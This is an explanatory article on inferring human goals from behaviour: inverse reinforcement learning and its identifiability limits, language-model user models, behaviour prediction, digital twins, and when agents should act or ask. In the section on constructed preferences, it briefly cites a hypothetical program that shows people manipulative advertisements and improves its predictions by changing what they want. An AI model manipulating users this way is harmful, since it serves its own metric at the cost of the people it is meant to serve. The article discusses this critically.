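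Pretraining may reduce the number of labels a model needs. Reorder, the best algorithm for new years in GLOBEM, also learns to put shuffled sequences of a person's behaviour back in order. This extra task needs no labels and may teach it patterns common to many people. In a new year, Reorder beat the best depression detectors by only about one percentage point. Xu and colleagues suggest adding other label-free tasks, such as predicting the next day's behaviour, much as language models learn by predicting missing words. A larger pretrained model would need to pass the same test on a year or an institution left out of both the pretraining and the later training on labels. Otherwise it could do well by recognising people it had already seen.

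## Can behaviour alone settle what a person wants?

More data and more recent labels would correct many of the errors described so far, but some would remain even if a model could predict everything a person would do in every situation. A person's behaviour depends on both what they want and how they choose, and different combinations of the two can lead to the same behaviour.

### Working backwards from acts to goals

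Inverse reinforcement learning is a machine-learning method that infers people's goals from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and a program learns to earn a high total. The inverse method starts with a person's actions and an assumption about how she chooses, such as that she usually picks the better option but sometimes errs at random. It then looks for the reward function that best explains her actions, but that function describes her preferences rather than her intentions.

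The method can be useful on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate what travellers care about in a route, such as traffic, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), knew that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a woman always walks home through a park, which takes 20 minutes and leads past a bakery, although the main road would take 15. The table shows each route's score under four goals she might have.

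| What she might value | Park | Main road |
|---|---|---|
| Trees (worth 3) and saving time (each minute costs 0.2) | −1 | −3 |
| The bakery (worth 3) and saving time (each minute costs 0.2) | −1 | −3 |
| Walking (each minute is worth 0.2) | 4 | 3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The first three goals all favour the park. The last goal also fits, because someone who values nothing can't choose wrongly. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) notes that this goal fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the goal that most clearly favours what the person did over the alternatives. This rules out the last goal, but it doesn't show whether she wants the trees or the bakery, and it would give the wrong answer if she simply likes walking.

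Watching her in other situations would help. If the bakery closed for a week, someone who went that way for the bakery would switch to the road. If a 12-minute path opened among the trees, someone who liked trees would take it, but someone who liked walking would keep to the longer route. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that observing a person in sufficiently different environments can reveal her reward function, up to a constant that doesn't affect her choices. But their proof requires the observer to know how she chooses.

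### Two smokers who act alike

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) don't assume that people are rational. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns her goals into acts and includes all her biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to suit it. For example, a perfectly rational person would act exactly like someone with the opposite goals who always picks the option that is worst by her own goals. Watching them in new situations wouldn't help, because they would act alike there too.

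Nobody is that perverse, but weakness of will creates a similar problem. Suppose a smoker's chance of buying cigarettes on a given day is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is twice the value she places on smoking, net of the price, plus the strength of her craving. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Considered wish to smoke | Failed wish to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Value she places on smoking, at today's price | +1 | −1 |
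| Strength of craving | 0 | 4 |
| Chance of buying today | 88% | 88% |
| Chance after a tax that costs her 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| Chance after a tax that costs her 1 | 50% | 50% |

The two smokers respond identically to every price, so a shop could forecast sales to both equally well. But an app meant to help them get what they want should leave the first alone and help the second avoid the shop. The same difficulty arises in the model where social media users have a reflective and an impulsive self.

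Choosing the simplest explanation would give the wrong answer for the smoker who wants to stop, because the correct explanation needs an extra number to represent her craving. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem is general. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the goals and the planner. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so an explanation and its opposite are almost equally simple.

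The simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are useless for working out what she wants. One is that her only goal is to do whatever she does. Another is that she has no goals and follows a fixed rule. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these contain hardly anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation would be longer because it would also have to describe her biases in detail. An explanation's length also depends on the programming language it is written in. A language with human psychology built in might make the realistic explanation the shortest, but only because its designers had already supplied the missing assumptions.

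### What could tell the smokers apart?

People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake. These judgements often agree, so people must share some assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone can't supply them, though they don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. In practice, the question is whether we can find assumptions weak enough to trust but strong enough to be useful.

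Other behaviour can help show what a person wants once we accept a few assumptions. A smoker who wants to stop may buy nicotine patches or ask her partner to hide the packet. Claiming that she wants to smoke and bought the patches by mistake would mean assuming a second kind of error, for which there is no other evidence.

Allowing for a known human weakness can also prevent a bad inference. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a standard model, which treated her choices as rational apart from random errors, assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allowed that she might give too much weight to the present never assigned this a high probability.

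Behaviour can rule out some wrong assumptions about how a person chooses, because no plausible goal makes them fit. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes an attempt to model a simulated driver with limited attention as one who noticed everything. The model couldn't reproduce the driver's behaviour, even with extra rewards and adjustments to how random and short-sighted its choices were. This test can eliminate a particular theory of how someone chooses, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof means that other theories, with different goals, will always survive.

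Predictive accuracy may be a poor way to choose between explanations of a person's behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks will be right on 99% of days. A model that includes her goal but has a few small errors about how she pursues it could be right less often.

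The simplest solution is to ask the smoker. Speech is behaviour too, so interpreting her answer requires assuming that people usually mean what they say. Surveys show that they don't always, but this assumption is much easier to accept than the assumption that people always choose what is best for them. Corrections provide similar evidence. If an app steers her away from the tobacconist and she turns it off, she may want to smoke, although she may also have turned it off during a craving. Turning it back on the next morning would show that it was a craving.

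Evidence from inside the body might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who decides to stay in against Bob. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are even better. If we could see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob, we could tell which she wanted. But we would first have to know which brain activity corresponds to which thought. A measure of craving would have the same problem, since researchers would probably have to validate it by asking people when they felt one.

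### How much harm does a wrong assumption do?

No model of human choice will be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred goals. They measure the distance between two sets of goals on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all ways of behaving in the same order. If an algorithm is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about the consequences of her actions, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they consider very large. However, a wrong guess about how randomly she chooses does no harm in the standard models.

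Even a tiny mistake about how a person values future rewards can matter. Suppose an algorithm assumes a woman values next week's rewards at 90% of today's, when the true figure is 91%. She values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, but choosing coffee also loses her 900 today and gains her 1,000 next week. At 90%, the loss and the gain would cancel out, and she would choose tea. At 91%, the gain is worth 910 today, so she chooses coffee. The algorithm would then rule out her true goals, because it predicts that anyone with those goals would choose tea.

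This problem depends on large gains and losses that almost cancel out, which may be rare in practice. Skalse and Abate say that excluding goals with this feature in advance might avoid the problem, provided the person's true goals aren't among them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also construct cases where a tiny error about how people choose leads to a huge error about their goals, but in these cases the person deviates from the model in exactly the acts that the algorithm happens to observe. Under a condition that rules this out, they prove that the average squared error in the inferred goals is at most proportional to the error in the model of choice. In tests on simple grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including data from human players, small errors about how people chose did not lead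 to large errors about their goals.

Their proof assumes that the data point to a single set of goals, so it doesn't address the problem of the two smokers. They also found a simple navigation task where their condition fails. They give no guarantee for a system that acts on the inferred goals in a new setting, where even a small error could have serious consequences. Their result is therefore more reassuring for a landing game than for an assistant that manages someone's life.

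Knowing what kind of errors people make seems to matter more for inferring their goals than how irrational they are. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that irrational behaviour sometimes made goals easier to infer, if the algorithm correctly modelled the kind of irrationality involved. Wrongly assuming that people were nearly rational harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted walker may head for a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. An algorithm that assumes she can see both will infer that the larger one is worth little more to her than the small one.

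People also get better at pursuing their goals, so the right assumption about how they choose may change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how an observer can infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well. It proves that some inference methods have guarantees and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

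### Two intentions in a public good game

*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied that method to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public good games. In each round, players decide how many of their tokens to put into a shared pot. In a typical game with four players, each token in the pot might pay 0.4 tokens to each player. A player who contributed a token would then lose 0.6 tokens, while the other three would gain 1.2 between them.

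The researchers first grouped players whose contributions followed similar patterns over time. They then fitted a model that combines inverse reinforcement learning with a hidden Markov model. Each hidden state is a reward function, which they call an intention, although it is closer to a preference.

The researchers decided how many intentions to include by comparing how well different versions of the model predicted data not used in training. They also used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. Lower BIC values are better.

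| Number of intentions | Improvement in prediction score | Increase in BIC |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.66 | 75.2 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0.31 | 88.7 |
| From 3 to 4 | 0.19 | 101.6 |
| From 4 to 5 | 0.19 | 114.4 |

The researchers chose two intentions because adding the second improved prediction the most and raised BIC the least. They would have chosen one based on BIC alone, or five based on prediction alone. Two is a reasonable compromise, but the data didn't determine the number.

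With two intentions, the model could describe several familiar kinds of player. Persistent free-riders mostly stayed in one state and steady cooperators in the other. It also allowed a new interpretation of players whom earlier studies had labelled "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues call 21.4% of participants "Switchers" because they had a roughly 40–50% chance of moving between the two states each round.

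That chance is close to 50%. If it were exactly 50%, knowing a player's intention in one round would not help predict her intention in the next, and a model with a single intention and erratic choices could predict her contributions equally well. Hausladen and colleagues interpret the switching as active experimentation, not noise, but confusion about the game might produce much the same record.

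They also found fewer Switchers in longer games, with the share falling from 41% of players in seven-round games to none in 30-round games. They suggest that people settle on a strategy with experience. But the games also differed in other ways. The seven-round games had groups of up to 100 people, and some of the 20-round games let players punish each other.

Nobody checked the labels "cooperative" and "defecting" independently. The researchers plotted players' contributions beside the inferred states and named the states from what they saw. To apply the names consistently, they then used a program to find which state rose when contributions peaked. A "cooperative intention" therefore means little more than a state in which people tend to contribute a lot. A player might contribute out of generosity, or to encourage others to give before she stops giving herself. The researchers could have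 checked the labels by asking players before each round what they planned to do and why.

Hausladen and colleagues' main practical advice is to be patient with a partner who stops cooperating, because many such lapses are brief. This advice doesn't depend on the labels, since a person following it only needs to know that contributions often recover.

### Is there always an answer to find?

So far we have assumed that people have definite goals, even if observers can't identify them. Another view is that people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and construct one on the spot. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that interaction helps create preferences as well as reveal them. If so, a model may fail to find a person's preference because the person hasn't formed one yet.

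The best evidence that people don't always have a settled price in mind comes from experiments in which irrelevant information changes their answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Ariely and colleagues, who found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. Those digits shouldn't affect someone with a firm price in mind. A person they do affect might still know that she wants chocolate, but have no settled view of what it is worth to her.

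Asking the same question repeatedly gives more mixed evidence. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, repeating six of the cases twice per session over three to five sessions within about two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were difficult. If they had answered at random, about 34–38% of their answers would have differed from their most common one. So most people had fairly stable views about the easier cases, or at least constructed the same answer each time.

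Changing an answer doesn't prove that someone had no view before. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time and consider fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore a lapse of attention, and that it is hard to tell the two apart from choices alone. Models' error rates were also 5–16% higher for the participants whose answers were least stable than for those whose answers were most stable.

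These studies concern prices and moral judgements, not plans. Someone who decided on Sunday to cycle to work still intends to on Monday morning, whether or not anyone asks her. Constructed preferences are a bigger problem when a system asks about something she has never considered, such as how much privacy she would give up for a better assistant.

It can be hard to judge from a person's behaviour whether a system has served them well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a program that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. The advertisements may have given people a new desire or led them to act against the desires they already had, and the purchases fit both explanations equally well. The program could keep improving its predictions of what people buy by changing what they want.

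## How well do language models infer what their users want?

To use a hidden Markov model, an analyst has to choose a small number of states and fit them to many people's records. A language model can read one person's emails, messages and documents and write that she is going to a friend's wedding and needs to rent a suit. Nobody has to list "needs a suit" as a possible state beforehand, and the model can make the inference with little or no training data from her.

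Software companies have long wanted to infer their users' goals. *The Lumière Project* (1998, reissued online in 2013), by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues at Microsoft, described statistical models that inferred software users' changing goals from their actions and queries. Prototypes led to the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97. The researchers had to develop a special language to turn software events into variables their models could use. A language model can skip that step because it can read the screen.

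This flexibility makes the old problem of labels harder. Colleagues can argue about an analyst's choice to call one hidden state "loyal", but a language model can write hundreds of labels about a single user, and a fluent sentence about her motives can sound convincing even if it is false.

### From a screenshot to a sentence

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes statements about a user, called propositions, and gives each a confidence score. Some propositions describe an intention, but many describe a preference, a habit or a fact such as the user's job.

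The paper illustrates the method with its first author, who likes ice cream. The system took screenshots as the author worked, and a model that handles images turned them into text. A filter then removed material that the author probably wouldn't want recorded. The remaining text showed the author switching between a paper and a video of an ice cream recipe. A language model first explained this by writing that the author seemed distracted, and then wrote the proposition "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing." It rated its confidence in the proposition at 6 out of 10 and also scored how quickly the proposition would go out of date.

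Later, the system produced a second proposition, also with a confidence of 6, that the author had messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It searched its store for related propositions, found the first one, and gave both to the language model with their supporting evidence. The model replaced them with "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", at a confidence of 10.

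In the example of the customer who chose between two brands, the model's probabilities determined how much each purchase changed the estimate. Here, the language model just writes a number for its confidence when asked. The jump from 6 to 10 seems too large, since someone who sends recipes during a meeting might be planning an office party. The first step can also go wrong, because people look at many things that don't reflect their plans. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) describes a similar system, whose instructions to the model include a warning that what is on the screen may not be what the user is doing or believes.

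### Do people agree with what the system infers?

In the first test of the General User Model, 18 people let it read 200 recent emails. Each person then judged 30 propositions, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. They judged 76% of the full system's propositions correct. The simplest version, which used only the current email and never revised anything, scored 74%, so the extra steps made no clear difference to accuracy. But people preferred the full system's propositions when they ranked the versions side by side.

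Shaikh and colleagues also describe the confidence scores as well calibrated. The full system's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.17. But a system that gave every proposition a 76% chance of being right would have scored about 0.18. The confidence scores did contain some information, since participants judged every proposition with a score of 10 to be correct.

In the second test, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of its propositions correct, but its confidence scores had a Brier score of 0.28 (lower is better). Giving every proposition a 79% chance would have scored 0.17, and giving every one a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. The system was mostly underconfident, so a developer could probably correct much of the error by adjusting its confidence scores to match users' ratings.

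An accuracy of 76% is hard to judge without knowing how many of the propositions would be true of almost anyone. Participants confirmed, for example, that they value their privacy or know that investments can lose money. One participant praised the system by saying people should use it instead of asking for zodiac signs, but horoscopes can also seem accurate because they fit almost anyone. A useful baseline would be how often people accept propositions based on a stranger's email. If they accepted 60% of those, the system's 76% would be much less impressive.

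Users can easily spot some mistakes. One participant's system read a phishing email and inferred, with fairly high confidence, that the participant was interested in its subject. Mistakes about why people do things are harder to spot.

#### Deeper explanations

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further and tried to infer motivations. A motivation can help explain an intention, but someone can be motivated to learn without having decided to study tonight.

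One system starts with observations from one day of computer use. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, looks for observations that recur or conflict and writes an "insight" to explain them. One observation can support several insights. The model then groups insights from different days in the same way to find lasting patterns. In one example, a researcher called Amy asks a chatbot to make her paper more theoretical, then rejects the result as "too pretentious". The system infers that she wants to seem sophisticated but worries about being inaccessible.

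Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days, then gave 174 ratings on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Half of the ratings were for these insights and half were for plainer observations from the General User Model.

| Statement that participants rated | Insights | Plain observations |
|---|---|---|
| "This statement about me is accurate" | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| It reveals something important about who I am, not just what I do | 1.17 | −0.37 |

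Zhao and colleagues conclude that the insights were deeper "without sacrificing accuracy", because the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). That conclusion is too strong for such a small study. Their figures are consistent with a true difference anywhere from about zero to 0.9 points, and 0.9 points would be a serious loss.

A bigger concern is that people may be unable to judge these insights. Some participants said the insights included things they hadn't realised. One said a therapist would need several meetings to reach the same conclusion. Another said that their view of themselves was blurry and that reading the insights was like looking in a mirror. The system may have found something real in these cases. But the less people know about their own motives, the less they have to check an insight against, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the insight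 is correct.

The insights may also change how people see themselves. One participant read an insight that described his time cooking with friends as in tension with his research, and implied that this was bad for him. He wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much. He eventually agreed that there was a tension, but not that it was a problem. Someone less sure of himself might have accepted both claims, and a researcher would then have counted the insight as accurate.

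Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the insights were useful. They asked 12 other people to rate 140 proposed actions that an AI agent could take to help with their tasks. Half of the proposals drew on insights about the person, and half on facts about the task. On a seven-point scale, people rated the first kind as better at addressing their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84) and both kinds as equally useful in the moment (4.87). This is some evidence that the insights were helpful, although a proposal to take more breaks might appeal to almost anyone writing a long report. Basing some proposals on insights about a different participant would show how much the personal details mattered.

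### Matching a labelled intent

A more objective test is to give a model a record and check whether it picks the intent that someone has already assigned to that record. *IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with three datasets. In the first, 23 people highlighted and annotated passages in 19 English articles, and the model had to choose among 12 reasons for each highlight, such as wanting a definition or to know how an idea developed. The second used lines of scripted dialogue with 30 possible intents, so the labels describe what fictional characters meant. The third used posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, which an earlier study had sorted by seven reasons for posting.

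The table shows the share of intents that each method got right. BERT and RoBERTa are older and much smaller language models. IntPro is a small model (about four billion parameters in the version shown) that the researchers trained on labelled examples from each dataset. It can also look up earlier labelled records from the person whose intent it is inferring.

| Method | Reading | Dialogue | Weibo posts |
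|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash, current situation only | 32% | 41% | 46% |
| Gemini-3-flash, plus the person's history | 40% | 46% | 68% |
| Better of BERT and RoBERTa | 45% | 46% | 67% |
| IntPro | 51% | 70% | 80% |

Gemini-3-flash is a far more capable general model than RoBERTa, but it was less accurate on the reading data, even when given the person's history. Developers can use a general model without labelled examples, but if they have a few thousand, they can get considerably better results by training a small model on them.

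IntPro also did poorly on rarer intents in the reading data, despite scoring 51% overall. Its F1 score was only 33% when every intent counted equally. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its guesses that are correct.

A person's history helped IntPro in some cases and misled it in others. In the dialogue data, a character says "You are really good", which could be sarcastic. IntPro correctly took this as sincere because the same character had offered sincere praise four times before. In the reading data, someone highlighted a technical term because they wanted a definition. IntPro found an earlier record in which the reader had wanted the history of a nearly identical term, and wrongly inferred the same intent. The travel app made the same kind of mistake when it expected a commuter to take the bus because she always had.

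The researchers therefore trained IntPro to decide when to use someone's history. On the reading data, it was right 49% of the time when it never used the history, 45% when it always did, and 51% when it could decide. In that last case, it used the history for only 12% of highlights.

Other researchers have tried to infer goals from a sequence of actions on a screen. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024) gives a model each action and a screenshot taken just before it. For example, if someone changes the departure station from London to Edinburgh and then selects 17 from a list of hours, the model could reasonably infer that they want a train from Edinburgh at around 5 p.m. The record doesn't show whether the person plans to travel or is only checking the price, and a label such as "find a train" would be correct either way.

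### Predicting what people do next

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict the next action of real Amazon shoppers, using 31,865 shopping sessions from 3,526 people. The researchers gave each model a simplified version of the current web page and all the shopper's earlier actions in the session, then had it predict the next click, search or exit. They also measured how well each model predicted whether the session would end in a purchase.

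| Method | Exact next action | F1 score for purchases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, instructions only | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, instructions only | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on shoppers' actions | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| The same model, also trained on invented reasons | 17.3% | 33.9% |

About 14% of the sessions ended in a purchase. If the test sessions had the same mix, predicting a purchase every time would give an F1 score of about 24%, higher than the score of any model that had only instructions. The trained models in the table scored higher than that. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

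The scores for the next action are low partly because the test is strict. *Customer-R1* (2025), which also predicts shoppers' actions, counts a predicted search as correct only if its text exactly matches the shopper's. A model that predicts "running shoes women" when the shopper types "women's running shoes" gets no credit, even though it has correctly inferred what she wants.

An explanation can help a model predict a person's behaviour without being the person's real reason, as the last row of the table illustrates. Amazon's records don't include shoppers' reasons for clicking, so Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent a reason for each action after seeing what the shopper had done. Training on these reasons improved predictions, especially of purchases, but Lu and colleagues say they were not trying to reproduce shoppers' actual thoughts. A smaller dataset, *OPeRA* (2025), is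 better suited to checking whether explanations match people's real reasons, because it includes 604 reasons that came from people, along with the actions of 51 shoppers.

In *Large Behavior Model* (2026), a model built for retail customers also predicted purchases better than leading general-purpose models did.

#### Three months on a video app

In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected records of everything 200 people did on the Chinese video app Kuaishou from September to November 2025, including watching, searching, shopping and talking to customer service. They tested 11 language models on 6,000 predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an overall score of 44.6 out of 100. Three people who tried a sample of the same tasks averaged 56.1.

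Those three people were strangers reading long logs, so a higher score is possible. Stronger models have come out since the test, and Chen and colleagues think it plausible that models will match or beat the human score.

The models used information specific to each person. For Qwen3-235B, the AUC was 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with somebody else's. This is the right kind of comparison, but a model could beat guessing just by noticing that some people like many videos and others almost none, so the result doesn't show that the model had inferred what anyone wanted. Comparing its predictions with ones based only on each user's past rate of likes would show how much the language model adds.

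A broad record may be especially useful for detecting plans to buy. Chen and colleagues used a language model to trace what had led to each of 180 purchases and similar events, then checked the results by hand. More than 60% involved clues over three days old, and 82% involved more than one part of the app. In one case, a user searched for the brand Xiaomi and bought something 12 days later, after seeing videos and a live stream. A model limited to a single visit would miss this connection. However, tracing backwards from purchases makes the clues look more reliable than they are, because it leaves out everyone who searched for Xiaomi and bought nothing.

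#### A month of phone use

For *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people's phone screens for a month, 1,800 hours in total. They trained a model called LongNAP to look up relevant notes about a person's past behaviour and predict the person's next several actions. A language model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 on how similar it was to what the person did.

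About 17% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, as did 26% of those made with high confidence. Its average score was 39% higher than that of the best method that only gave a language model instructions. These results don't show whether LongNAP would beat a simple rule based on which app the person usually opens next.

A score of 0.5 is also a fairly lenient standard. In one example, the person was switching between a cricket match and charts from an experiment. A prediction that scored 0.52 included both activities but ended with the person reading YouTube comments, when they had gone back to the charts. That error would matter if an assistant were deciding whether to offer help with the experiment.

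The record of what people did was itself partly inferred, because a model wrote the descriptions of their actions from screenshots. When the researchers compared such descriptions with ones written by people, the best version of the method scored 0.70 on the same scale. Some predictions may therefore have been marked wrong because the description was wrong, and others may have been marked right because they matched an error in it.

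### Digital twins and the average person

A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, based on information about that person. Most studies compare the twin's answers with the person's own survey answers about attitudes, personality and preferences, which are related to intention.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which twins built from interviews matched people's answers to a social survey 83% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Twins that had only demographic information scored 74%. Twins built from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, which has more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans, scored 88% on a similar measure.

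A twin can get a high score with little information about the person. Suppose that people rate a holiday at 85 out of 100 on average and a visit to the dentist at 15, and that one woman rates them at 95 and 5. A twin that predicts the average ratings for everyone would be off by only ten points on each of her ratings, and it would correctly predict that she prefers the holiday.

In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins with detailed information about each person had an average accuracy of 0.748. Twins with only demographic information scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. So the twins could achieve almost all of their improvement over random answers without the detailed information.

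Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared twins with the simplest alternative, predicting the average answer to each question for everyone. The average was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. They then subtracted each question's average answer and measured how much of the remaining variation between people the twins explained. The table shows the results for two of the datasets. The first covers 18 studies, and its main results come from 1,728 people.

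| Method | 18 studies | Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no information about the person | 0.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1, demographics only | 2.2% | – |
| Main twin, detailed personal record | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Standard statistical model, same records | 9.0% | 15.4% |

Newer models didn't help. In the 18 studies, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained between 2.2% and 3.4%. Training models on people's answers made the models' predictions more varied, so the twins looked more like a real population, but it made the models worse at predicting how a particular person would answer a particular question.

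The statistical model had an advantage because it learned from other participants' answers to the same question, which the language model did not have. A firm that wants to predict the answers of a million customers could get this advantage by surveying a few thousand of them first. The comparison also shows that the personal records contained useful information that the twins failed to use.

The twins' small success was real, since the 4.4% fell to less than 0.04% when Ahn and colleagues assigned each person's predictions to somebody else. Researchers who ask users to rate inferences about themselves could run the same check by mixing in inferences about other people.

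People's answers are somewhat random, so no twin could predict them perfectly. In Twin-2K-500, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation between people was stable. The twin accounted for 5.3% of the variation, about 9% of what was possible, so most of the variation it missed was stable.

People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the stable differences in how individuals answered particular questions, compared with about 10% for the twin. But a firm that already had a person's answer to the same question wouldn't need a twin.

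The twins did better when the record was relevant to the question. In Twin-2K-500, they explained 13.4% of the variation through these question-specific differences on questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on other topics. Someone's general outlook may reveal a lot about her views on taxes but very little about how she would respond in an unfamiliar experiment.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found something similar for personality questionnaires. Many of the models it tested gave answers close to the average person's, even when they had text written by the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

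### Repeated runs, later months and different people

Language models can give different answers to the same question, and small changes in the instructions can also affect their answers. Liu and colleagues report two results for Gemini-3-flash on the same 1,680 lines of dialogue, both without the speaker's history. It was right 41% of the time in one comparison and 50% in the other. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a large gap over so many lines, so the cause is more likely a difference in the set-up, perhaps in the wording of the instructions. A company that rewrites a system's instructions after testing it should test it again.

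There is less evidence on how long the inferences stay true. The General User Model used five days of people's screen activity, and some participants in the Behavior Latticing study recorded only four. One of them, who was on spring break, said several insights described her that week but not how she saw herself in general. More days of data would help with this, but wouldn't show how soon a correct inference about a plan goes out of date.

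The General User Model has a language model guess how quickly each proposition about a user will become stale. The hidden Markov model of job-seekers estimated something similar from months of records. Shaikh and colleagues asked people only whether propositions were true at the time, so they would have to ask the same people again later to check the guesses about staleness.

People's interests can also change quickly. When Chen and colleagues compared the topics that Kuaishou users engaged with on consecutive days, only about 37% of the topics from either day appeared on both. Some of this change probably reflects what the app showed them. Giving models more of a user's history didn't reliably improve their predictions, even for users with very long records.

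One clear advantage of language models is that they can work for a new person without retraining. When Shaikh and colleagues trained LongNAP on some phone users and tested it on others, it scored 13% higher than the best alternative, a general model that had seen a few examples. But all 20 people were in the same study. Most of the 18 people who tested the General User Model on their email came from a single academic institution, and their median age was 26, so the results may not apply to people who use computers very differently.

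The Kuaishou study suggests that language models are most likely to misjudge people with unusual habits and customers who are about to leave. Real users differed from one another much more than each varied over time, but this contrast nearly disappeared in the models' predictions, which were too similar across people. The models also predicted too many likes, purchases and other active responses, and were politer and less angry than real customers when imitating complaints about a product. A company that checked only its system's average accuracy could miss how poorly it works for these two groups.

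## When should an AI system act on an inferred intention, and when should it ask?

Personal agents released in 2026, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, can buy things, make bookings and send messages for their users. When an agent infers that its user wants something done, it can act straight away, ask first or do nothing.

### A rule for acting or asking

Suppose an agent infers from a woman's messages that she intends to travel to Edinburgh and wants a train ticket. Let *p* be the probability that she wants it, *b* the benefit to her if the agent buys a ticket she wants, *c* the cost to her if it buys one she doesn't want, and *q* the cost of answering a question. Buying the ticket straight away is worth, on average:

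pb − (1 − p)c

If the agent asks first and she answers correctly, it never buys an unwanted ticket, but she always has to deal with the question. Asking is therefore worth:

pb − q

If an AI system has inferred what a person wants, let *p* be the probability that it is right. Acting on a correct inference gains *b*, acting on a wrong one loses *c*, and asking first loses *q*. With *b* = 10, *c* = 50, *q* = 1 and *p* = 0.8, acting without asking has an expected value of −2, while asking and then acting only if the inference is confirmed has an expected value of 7. Acting without asking is better only if the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − *p*)*c*, is less than *q*, which here requires *p* above 0.98. Doing nothing has a value of zero, so asking is better than doing nothing once *p* is above 0.1.

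The benefit *b* doesn't affect the choice between acting and asking, because she gets any ticket she wants either way. The cost of a mistake matters much more, as these invented figures show.

| What the agent would do | Cost if she doesn't want it | Act without asking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | 50 | 98% |
| Reserve a ticket that she can cancel | 5 | 80% |
| Draft a message for her to send | 2 | 50% |

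*Value of Information* (2026) extends this rule to cases with many possible intentions and questions. An agent should ask only if the answer would improve its final decision enough to outweigh the burden of asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea to principles set out by Eric Horvitz, who also worked on the research behind Microsoft's Office Assistant.

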